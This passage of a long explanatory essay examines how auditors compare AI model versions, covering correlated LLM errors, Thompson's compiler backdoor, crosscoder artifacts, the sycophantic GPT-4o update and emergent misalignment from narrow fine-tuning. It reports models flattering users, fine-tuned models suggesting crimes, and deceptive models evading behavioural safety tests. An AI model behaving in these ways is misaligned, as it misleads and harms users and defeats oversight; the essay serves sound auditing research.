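The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting their work. They had claimed only that the technique may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software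 Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models have more reasons than the students did to make the same mistakes. Their developers train them on much of the same internet text, use similar designs and sometimes build on one another's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

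One set of results covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance.

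Random choice is an easy standard to exceed. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree more often than chance. But the reason for the agreement matters little to an auditor, because the comparison misses the shared error either way.

Suppose a new model gets 100 questions wrong, and the reference also gets 50 of them wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those 50, comparing them misses 30 of the new model's errors and reveals the other 70. If they picked their wrong answers at random, the comparison would miss only about 17. The reference is very useful in both cases, although neither model is reliable on these questions.

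Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. An auditor can avoid both sources of similarity by choosing a reference model from another company with a different design. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. On one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

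A weak reference model makes many mistakes, so it produces many differences that aren't caused by errors in the new model. A strong one produces fewer false alarms but is more likely to share the new model's remaining errors. Liu and colleagues expect a more powerful group of models to make their disagreements more trustworthy. This is plausible, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such a group would also agree on more wrong answers.

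Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company.

A simple formula shows how far more references can help. Let s be the share of the new model's faults that every available model has. Suppose each reference independently shares any other fault with probability q. After k comparisons, the share of faults still hidden is

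s + (1 − s)qᵏ

If every available model shares 20 per cent of the audited model's faults (s), and each reference independently has a 30 per cent chance (q) of sharing any other fault, then one reference leaves 44 per cent of the faults hidden, two leave about 27 per cent and three leave about 22 per cent. A hundred references would still leave 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real references are never fully independent, but the limit is real because another model helps only with faults that it doesn't share. To measure s, the auditor needs questions with known correct answers, because comparing models with each other can't reveal the faults they all share.

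### A flaw that the compiler passes on

The faults so far have been accidents. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how somebody could deliberately hide a flaw from anyone who reads the code. He describes a compiler with two secret additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it inserts a backdoor that lets Thompson log in. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both additions into the copy.

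Once the compiler contained a backdoor, Thompson could remove every trace of it from the compiler's source code, the text that programmers read. Anyone who compiled this clean source with the corrupted compiler would get another corrupted compiler. Comparing the old and new source would not reveal the backdoor, and neither would comparing the compiled programs, because both of them contain it.

A second compiler can break this chain. An auditor can't simply compare the two compilers' finished programs, because those programs differ in thousands of harmless ways. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) sets out a method that removes these differences. It starts from the suspect compiler's clean source code and has three steps.

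1. The auditor compiles the source with a different compiler, which they trust. The resulting program should do what the source specifies, although its instructions will look different from the suspect's.
2. The auditor uses this new program to compile the same source again.
3. The auditor compares the second result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden backdoor, it should be identical to the auditor's copy, because both were compiled from the same source by a compiler that follows that source. If it has one, the auditor's copy won't, and the two won't match. The check assumes that the suspect was originally compiled by its own earlier copy and that the same input always produces the same output.

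Wheeler later explained how his method differs from N-version programming. One important difference is that it requires less independence. N-version programming needs separate programs that don't fail together on any input they might meet, while Wheeler's check needs only a trusted compiler that doesn't tamper with this particular source in the same way. Two programmers can easily make the same mistake about angles, but they are very unlikely to invent the same secret backdoor by accident. Independence therefore protects much better against sabotage by one party than against a mistake everyone would naturally make.

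The auditor still has to trust the second compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* quotes Evron, who called this "an endless process of trust" when Wheeler presented a fuller version of the work on a mailing list. Wheeler agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy, but argued that checking one compiler against another gives them more reason for confidence, because an attacker would have to corrupt both instead of one.

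A language model has no source code that specifies its behaviour, so an auditor can't rebuild it through a second company's tools and expect identical weights. Even for compilers, a perfect match proves only that the program corresponds to its source. If the source itself contains a backdoor, both compilers will include it, and the auditor will find it only by reading the code.

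## Changes that a comparison misses or wrongly reports

Wheeler's check compares two programs bit by bit, so it detects every difference. Methods for comparing models have to select, group or average to produce something readable, which can hide a change. They can also report a change that never happened. The third premise, that the diff shows every change that matters, fails if an important change is lost. False reports also harm an audit, because checking them takes time away from examining real changes.

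### New concepts filed under old ones

A crosscoder has limited room in the dictionary it learns for two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why training fills that room mainly with shared features. Each feature removes some error but adds a penalty, which keeps few features active at once. Suppose a feature that describes only one model removes 5 units of error and adds a penalty of 3, for a net gain of 2. A feature that describes both models equally well removes 10 and adds a penalty of 6, for a net gain of 4. Each takes up one place in the dictionary, so training favors the shared feature when places run short.

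An exclusive feature gets a place in the dictionary only if it is active more often than a shared one, usually because it covers several unrelated concepts. When the researchers compared two small Claude models, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. In artificial data, the effect appeared when a dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, and disappeared when it had 4,096 places for 450. The researchers present these results as preliminary, but they think real models resemble the more crowded case, because even their largest dictionaries cover far less than everything a model represents.

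If a new concept doesn't get its own feature, a crosscoder may represent it with a similar old one. Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a basic bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor who relied on the dictionary would think the old edition already contained the concept. If the pharmacy's new assistant had learned to agree with customers' self-diagnoses, a crosscoder could represent that habit with an existing feature for politeness.

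Nobody can count such misses in a real model without a complete list of its concepts, and no such list exists. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore compared crosscoders on artificial models. They generated 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Of these, 102 were exclusive to one model or the other, split about evenly, and the models shared the rest. Each artificial activation combined a few concepts. The researchers also applied a random transformation to the second model's directions to imitate a difference in design.

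The exclusive concepts appeared later in training than the shared ones in every type of crosscoder the researchers trained on this data. The dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves part of its dictionary for each model, shortened the delay. Its advantage in recovering the 102 concepts was greatest when the dictionary had fewer places than there were concepts in total, which the researchers consider the most realistic case.

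Some of the crosscoder's extra false alarms were features that matched no concept, and the researchers think that checking whether a feature makes sense might catch them. Others were concepts shared by both models that the crosscoder had assigned to only one. These are probably harder to catch, because the features make sense and the only error is which model they were assigned to.

The choice of tool also changed what the researchers found in real models. When they compared Llama with Qwen, the standard crosscoder found only one of the political features, a less exclusive version of the Chinese Communist Party alignment feature. It did not find the American exceptionalism feature. The dedicated crosscoder found more, but it missed some of the narrower Chinese features when the researchers reserved 1 or 3 per cent of the dictionary for each model instead of 5. An auditor has to choose that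 percentage before knowing how many differences there are.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* measures how much of a change in behaviour a crosscoder misses. The researchers took activations from the middle of a base Gemma model and added the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the base and chat models' activations. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and checked how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. The reconstruction closed 60 per cent of the gap, but so did the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, when they added that instead. The two percentages can total more than 100 because the effects don't simply add up. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference did better, with its reconstruction closing 88 per cent of the gap and the part it missed closing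 30 per cent.

### The model that assumed its users were women

Two teams compared the answers of a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with those of the original, and both missed the planted change. Other researchers had fine-tuned the model to assume that its user is female, which affects its answer when somebody asks what to wear to a wedding. Kempf and colleagues used both of their pipelines for the comparison, and Google DeepMind used its agents.

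They did find other differences. Kempf and colleagues' pipelines reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers, repeated itself more and made up more facts. Google DeepMind's agents reported that it wrote single paragraphs where the original used headings and bullet points. In conversations where safety was at stake, the original also said it was an AI, while the fine-tuned model offered support without saying so. Google DeepMind spot-checked several of its agents' findings, and they seemed to be true.

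Kempf and colleagues investigated why their pipelines had failed. They first confirmed that the model did assume a female user when asked questions like the one about the wedding. They then had Claude rate their 1,000 prompts from WildChat for how likely each was to reveal the assumption, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. For each of these, they collected 200 new answers from both models. Fewer than 7 per cent of either model's answers assumed a female user. The original model's rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. They got the same result with 513 highly rated prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000.

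The judge was also unreliable. Two answers about what to pack for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one of them as assuming a female reader.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that a method that uses only a model's answers can't find a difference that doesn't appear in them. They add that prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might still have exposed this one. That seems likely, but an auditor would choose such prompts only after suspecting the problem, and model diffing is appealing because it should find problems nobody suspected.

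Google DeepMind blames the fine-tuned model for the failure. It suspects that fine-tuning slightly "lobotomized" this model, as it does many experimental ones, making the side effects more noticeable than the intended behaviour. This is a fair defence of the agents, but an auditor can face the same problem, because a real update also changes many things at once and the most noticeable change may not be the most important. Each run of the agent reports at most one difference, so any run that reports an obvious change in length leaves out a rare assumption about gender.

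In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues looked for the points in an answer where two versions of Gemini differed most in their predictions of the next token, and had both versions continue from there. Most of these differences were trivial formatting choices, such as whether to mark a formula with one dollar sign or two.

The scores that Kempf and colleagues use cannot reveal a miss, as they acknowledge. Accuracy and frequency describe only the differences that a method reports. To know how complete a diff is, an auditor would need

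share found = real differences reported ÷ all real differences

and nobody knows the second number for two real models. The researchers knew that their pipelines had missed the assumption about gender only because somebody had planted it.

They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this by showing that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can use this bias to identify the subject. A commercial update that trains a model on many subjects would probably leave a less readable trace. Deliberate concealment can also defeat individual methods, and Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive models.

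### How many samples a rare change takes

A method can also miss a change because the behaviour is rare. Suppose an update doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If a tester collects 1,000 answers from each version of the model, there is about a 74 per cent chance that none of them will be dangerous.

To work out how many answers the tester needs, let p₁ be the old rate, p₂ the new rate and n the number of answers from each model. On average, the new model will give n(p₂ − p₁) more dangerous answers than the old one. This difference varies by chance from test to test, with a standard deviation of about √(n(p₁ + p₂)) when both rates are small.

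Researchers usually want a test that reports a difference no more than 5 per cent of the time when there is none, and detects a real one 80 per cent of the time. The second figure is the test's power. To meet the 5 per cent limit, the tester should report a difference only if it is larger than 1.96 standard deviations. If the average difference were exactly that large, chance would push the result below the threshold half of the time. The average has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher for the test to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Therefore

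n(p₂ − p₁) = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(n(p₁ + p₂))

and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The tester needs about 235,000 answers from each model, or 470,000 altogether. In a typical test of that size, the old model would give about 24 dangerous answers and the new one about 47.

It takes far fewer answers to check the new model against a fixed limit. If a model's answers are dangerous at a rate p, the chance that n of them in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 answers, this is

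0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the tester collects 30,000 answers and all are harmless, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 10,000. This takes about a sixteenth as many answers as the comparison between versions.

Both models in the example would almost certainly fail the fixed limit, since about three of the old model's 30,000 answers would be dangerous, and about six of the new model's. The tester would learn that neither model is safe enough, which is usually sufficient to decide against a release, but could not tell with any confidence that the new one is worse. To pass reliably, a model has to be much safer than the limit. Even one with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would give at least one dangerous answer, and so fail, about a quarter of the time.

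These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real use and that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly called one harmless answer in 1,000 dangerous, it would raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 answers, ten times the number of dangerous answers the old model actually gave.

An auditor needs fewer samples when they look where the behaviour is common. Google DeepMind's agents try to do this by choosing their own prompts, but they still need a hint of where to look. In one test, a model was instructed to switch to British spelling whenever a prompt contained spelling mistakes, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained any. One agent ended up reporting that the two models answered differently when asked whether they were Gemini.

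Amplification makes the behaviour more common. Goodfire raised the rate in its medical model to 1 in 30, at which about 90 answers give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful one. But an auditor cannot tell from the amplified rate whether an update has doubled the real one. Finding that out still requires ordinary sampling and the 235,000 answers.

### Features that look new but are not

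Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that a crosscoder can also report differences that don't exist. They used the original type of crosscoder to compare the raw and chat versions of a small Gemma 2 model. It identified 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them were also in the raw model.

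The cause was the penalty that keeps few features active. For a feature with strength f, the penalty is

penalty = f × (‖dʳᵃʷ‖ + ‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖)

where the two terms in brackets are the lengths of the feature's arrows for the raw and chat models. This can go wrong in two ways. If a concept matters less in the raw model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink its raw arrow all the way to zero. The concept is still in the raw model, but the crosscoder now counts it as part of the error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

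The other fault, latent decoupling, can split one concept into two. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 and an arrow of length 1 in both models. The penalty for a single shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared one. The crosscoder may then show that the chat model lost an old concept and gained a new one, when nothing changed. The researchers found such pairs whose arrows pointed in exactly the same direction. Each pair uses two places in the dictionary, so a crosscoder can leave out real differences for lack of room.

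To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take the chat arrow of a supposedly new feature and calculate what multiple of it best fits each model's data:

ν = best multiple for the raw model ÷ best multiple for the chat model

A ν near 0 means the feature is probably new, while a ν near 1 means both models have it to a similar degree. Calculating ν for the crosscoder's errors reveals complete shrinkage, and calculating it for the activations the crosscoder rebuilt reveals latent decoupling.

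They also found that a method called BatchTopK avoids most of the errors by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features. With this change, most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone really were specific to it. They included features for refusing requests, for detecting false information and for personal questions to the model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK and still got some false differences. They tested their features by translating each one's direction into the other model's space, without using the crosscoder, and then steering both models. Many of the features that the standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive to one model had almost the same effect on both. The dedicated version of the crosscoder produced fewer of these false differences.

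A comparison can also report a real change inside the model that may not affect its behavior. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the old model represents refusal by the arrow (1, 0) and the new one by (0.8, 0.6). Both arrows have length 1, but their difference is (−0.2, 0.6), which has length of about 0.63. A method based on this difference will report a substantial change. But if the later layers have adjusted to the new direction, the model may refuse exactly the same requests as before.

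Fine-tuning may also change which concepts are active together. In comparisons of a raw model with an assistant, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost the same number of exclusive features in each. The ones they could interpret were about similar things, such as chatbot behaviour. They reproduced this pattern in artificial data by giving both models the same concepts but making some of them active at different times. They think this could explain at least part of what they saw in the real models, but haven't established it.

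An auditor should not dismiss all such features as false alarms, because a concept that both models have may still affect behaviour differently if the new model uses it in new situations. Barez and colleagues recommend treating every feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. For example, if an autoencoder found a feature for confessing to past mistakes only in the fine-tuned model, that would not prove that the model uses the feature.

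Testing these hypotheses takes a lot of work. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary reserved 6,554 feature slots for each model, so a person spending ten minutes on each feature would need more than 1,000 hours per model. They automated most of the work, using about 500,000 Claude queries per comparison to interpret the features.

An auditor can estimate how often a method raises false alarms by comparing a model with itself. Google DeepMind did this with its agents, which rarely reported a difference. There is no equally simple test for missed changes. Planting a change and looking for it measures only how well the method finds changes of that kind.

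### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

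OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model was trained and which tests it had passed.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when examined separately, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

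OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the combined model in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. It looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

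Expert testers also talked to the model. Some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from the other tests. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

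OpenAI had compared the two versions, and both users and testers had noticed a difference. But the A/B test measured whether people liked the new version, and people often like flattery, so some of the sycophancy probably registered as an improvement.

Jiralerspong and Bricken write that model diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour before release. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* asks whether it could have caught the problem and answers "Maybe". There are good reasons to think it could have. The behaviour was common enough to become obvious within two days, unlike the Gemma model's assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues' pipelines can also detect changes in tone, since they described one version of Gemini as more conversational than the other. A report that the new GPT-4o agreed with users' plans more often, with a percentage, would have been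 much harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off.

But their pipelines compare single answers to isolated prompts. OpenAI said that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so a comparison of single answers might have understated the problem. The sycophancy would also have been one item on a list of differences, and might have been described as "more supportive", which sounds like a success. OpenAI already had a warning about the model's tone but released the model because other results were good. Model diffing would probably have detected the change, but whether it would have stopped the release is much less certain.

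A diff would also have left out any sycophancy the old version already had, whereas a test with a fixed pass mark would have included it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

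## When unchanged parts fail in a changed system

The fourth premise is that what did not change is still safe. If an unchanged part had become dangerous, even a diff that listed every change would not be enough. Software engineers rely on a version of this premise whenever they change a program and rerun only some of its old tests.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

A large program can have thousands of tests, and running them all may take hours or days. Regression test selection means choosing which tests to rerun after a change. Rothermel and Harrold's 1997 paper, *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, describes a method they call safe because, under certain conditions, it never leaves out a test that would reveal a fault in the new version.

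One of their examples is a small procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests.

| Test | Contents of the file | Correct result | Route through the old program |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Nothing | 0 | Skips the loop that reads numbers |
| t2 | −1 | Error | Enters the loop, takes the error branch and stops |
| t3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Goes round the loop for each number, then averages them |

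A programmer adds a statement to the error branch and accidentally deletes one from the part of the loop that handles valid numbers.

1. Engineers have already run each test on the old program and recorded which branches it took.
2. Software draws a map of each version, called a control flow graph, which shows every statement and what can follow it.
3. The software moves through both maps together from the start, comparing the text of the statements.
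4. Where the text differs, it selects every test whose recorded route reached that point in the old program, and follows that path no further.

The software finds the added statement in the error branch and selects t2. It finds the deletion in the loop and selects t3. The code that runs for an empty file is unchanged, so the software leaves out t1.

To see why this is safe, let P(t) be the old program's output on test t, P′(t) the new program's output, and S(t) the correct output according to the specification. A test that the method leaves out runs the same statements in the same order in both versions, so

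P′(t) = P(t) = S(t)

The first equality holds only if everything except the program stays the same, including the data, the machine and any other software. Rothermel and Harrold call this controlled regression testing and report that no existing technique could select tests safely without it. The second equality holds only if the old program passed the test. Rothermel and Harrold also assume that engineers have removed obsolete tests, such as those whose specified output is no longer correct.

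The proof therefore covers unchanged code only in unchanged conditions, and only where the old version was right.

Under those conditions, the savings can be large. On a 49,316-line component of an internet game, the method selected an average of 4.8 per cent of 1,035 tests and cut total testing time by 82 to 93 per cent. On seven much smaller programs, it selected 55.6 per cent of the tests on average, and 93.6 per cent for one of them. Selection saves little when most tests run through the changed code. Researchers tried another technique, TestTube, on versions of KornShell, a Unix command interpreter, and it selected all 16 tests for 80 per cent of them. Many of those tests exercised every component of the program.

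Running fewer tests than the safe method selects risks missing a fault. In one faulty version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 of 5,542 tests ran the changed code, but only three revealed the fault. A test picked at random from the 4,658 would have had a 0.064 per cent chance of revealing it.

Facebook accepts a small risk of missing faults in return for cheaper testing. In 2019, its engineers described a system that uses a large record of past test results to predict which tests a new change is likely to break. It halved the cost of testing infrastructure while reporting more than 95 per cent of individual test failures and more than 99.9 per cent of faulty changes. Faulty changes are easier to catch than individual failures, because a change that breaks ten tests is caught if any one of them runs.

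Selection works well here because engineers can trace which code each test uses or learn from a long history of changes and results.

### Tests that preserve old faults

Rothermel and Harrold judge each test by the specified output, S(t). Engineers often lack a specification that covers every case, so they save whatever the program currently produces and treat any later difference as a failure. The two kinds of test have different pass conditions:

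saved-output test: P′(t) = P(t)

specification test: P′(t) = S(t)

If the old averaging program had returned 3 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a saved-output test would record 3 as the right answer. Every later version with the same fault would pass. A programmer who fixed the fault would see the test fail, and might undo the fix to make it pass again.

Saved outputs are still useful for detecting accidental changes, but comparing new answers with them doesn't test whether the answers are correct. If the pharmacy graded its new assistant by how closely its answers matched the old one's, the wrong paracetamol dose would get full marks because both assistants gave it.

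### The Ariane 5 rocket

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, it kept running into the flight so that the launch crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the function to run after liftoff. The engineers kept it anyway, and the board presumed they did so because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

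During the flight, the function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

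The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, both to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That belief was wrong for horizontal velocity on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on it.

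The missing protection did no harm on the old rocket's flight path, unlike a wrong medicine dose that both versions of an assistant give. Comparing the two units' software would have shown very little, since the two were practically the same. The old tests would probably have passed too, if they used Ariane 4's flight path. Finding the fault required running the old software under the new rocket's conditions. The board says engineers could have done this on the ground with simulated signals and a turntable, and that the test would have exposed the failure.

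The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models. The board accepted that the reasons were technically valid but still saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

### The unchanged sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators certify many new aircraft as changed versions of older ones. In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending the certificate for an earlier generation, the 737 NG. Some parts of the design and its certification went back to the first 737, certified in 1967.

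The new aircraft's engines differed in size and position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led Boeing to add a software function called MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected that MCAS pushed the aircraft's noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall. The first safety issue on the FAA's later list (2021) was the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air.

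The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA certified the plane's flight controls. The FAA set up the review team from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must assess the changed parts of a design and the areas they affect, but doesn't have to reassess the rest. The team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked well for separate, self-contained changes but did not adequately cover how changes interact with existing systems or with the crew.

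The angle-of-attack system had not changed from the 737 NG, and none of the changes affected it, so the rule did not require a reassessment. But MCAS, which the 737 NG did not have, used the system's readings, and a wrong reading could trigger it. From the preliminary accident information, the team observed that both crashes appeared to involve an interaction between the two systems.

The rule required a review of the areas MCAS affected, but not of those that affected MCAS, such as the sensor. Members of the team recommended that certification cover the "change, areas affected by the change, and areas affecting a change". They also wanted regulators to treat the whole aircraft as affected until someone showed otherwise, with the depth of the assessment proportional to the change's effect on the aircraft.

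Selecting old tests more carefully would not have been enough here, because no test written for the 737 NG could have covered the sensor's effect on MCAS. Rothermel and Harrold treat writing new tests as a separate part of regression testing, and their method does not include it.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Language models can go wrong in a similar way when fine-tuning on one subject activates something that was harmless in the old model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not explain it.

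According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues found that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. An auditor who reran only the programming tests, because the fine-tuning data was all about programming, would have missed these answers.

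In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause. They first showed that the effect was not specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused misalignment, and they did so in every field. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

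The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations as it processed some of its pretraining text. This gave them a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They narrowed it down in three steps.

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that most strongly made it misbehave.
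3. They subtracted the ten from the fine-tuned models to check that this reduced the misbehaviour.

The feature with the strongest effect represented what the researchers call a "toxic persona", a type of character the model can imitate. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned without any fine-tuning, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

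The results suggest that GPT-4o had already learned to represent such characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made it use that representation more. The researchers found further support when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. It also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each answer, which contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers infer that the behaviour may have been easy to learn because the model already represented it.

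OpenAI found the feature by comparing two versions of a model, so the study is also a success for model diffing. In some cases, the researchers could use the feature to detect misalignment before their ordinary tests did. But the feature stood out because its activity had risen, so an auditor examining only the original GPT-4o would have had much less reason to pick it out of 2.1 million features. Comparing GPT-4o with an earlier GPT model might have shown the feature as shared by both.

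### How much was there before

Later studies have looked for the same thing in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters used in jailbreaks became more active, while features for safety and for being an assistant became less active. When they amplified single features in a model without this fine-tuning, up to 62 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

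Instead of comparing two models, Nadaf examined a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model received the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code and sport, and found that the differences lay in largely the same few directions.

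Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model's activations, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Without this addition, the original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 responses to the eight standard questions, so an auditor relying on that test would have approved it.

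The experiment covers only one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the intervention may have interfered with learning more broadly than a clean test would. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. If anything, the code presented as teaching material produced slightly more misaligned answers.

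*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different kind of damage, in which fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes an experiment to test whether the assistant can shift towards harmful characters while that ability stays intact. If the assistant can't, the existing persona features would be only part of the explanation for emergent misalignment.

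A baseline model's good behaviour can be a poor guide to how it will respond to an update. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models, each pretrained differently, on three harmful datasets. Some had much lower rates of misalignment than others beforehand, but all four became misaligned whichever dataset was used.

Emergent misalignment is still a change in behaviour, and a comparison that covered enough subjects would show it. The experiments bear on the fourth premise because they show that an auditor can't assume a subject is still safe just because the update did not mention it.

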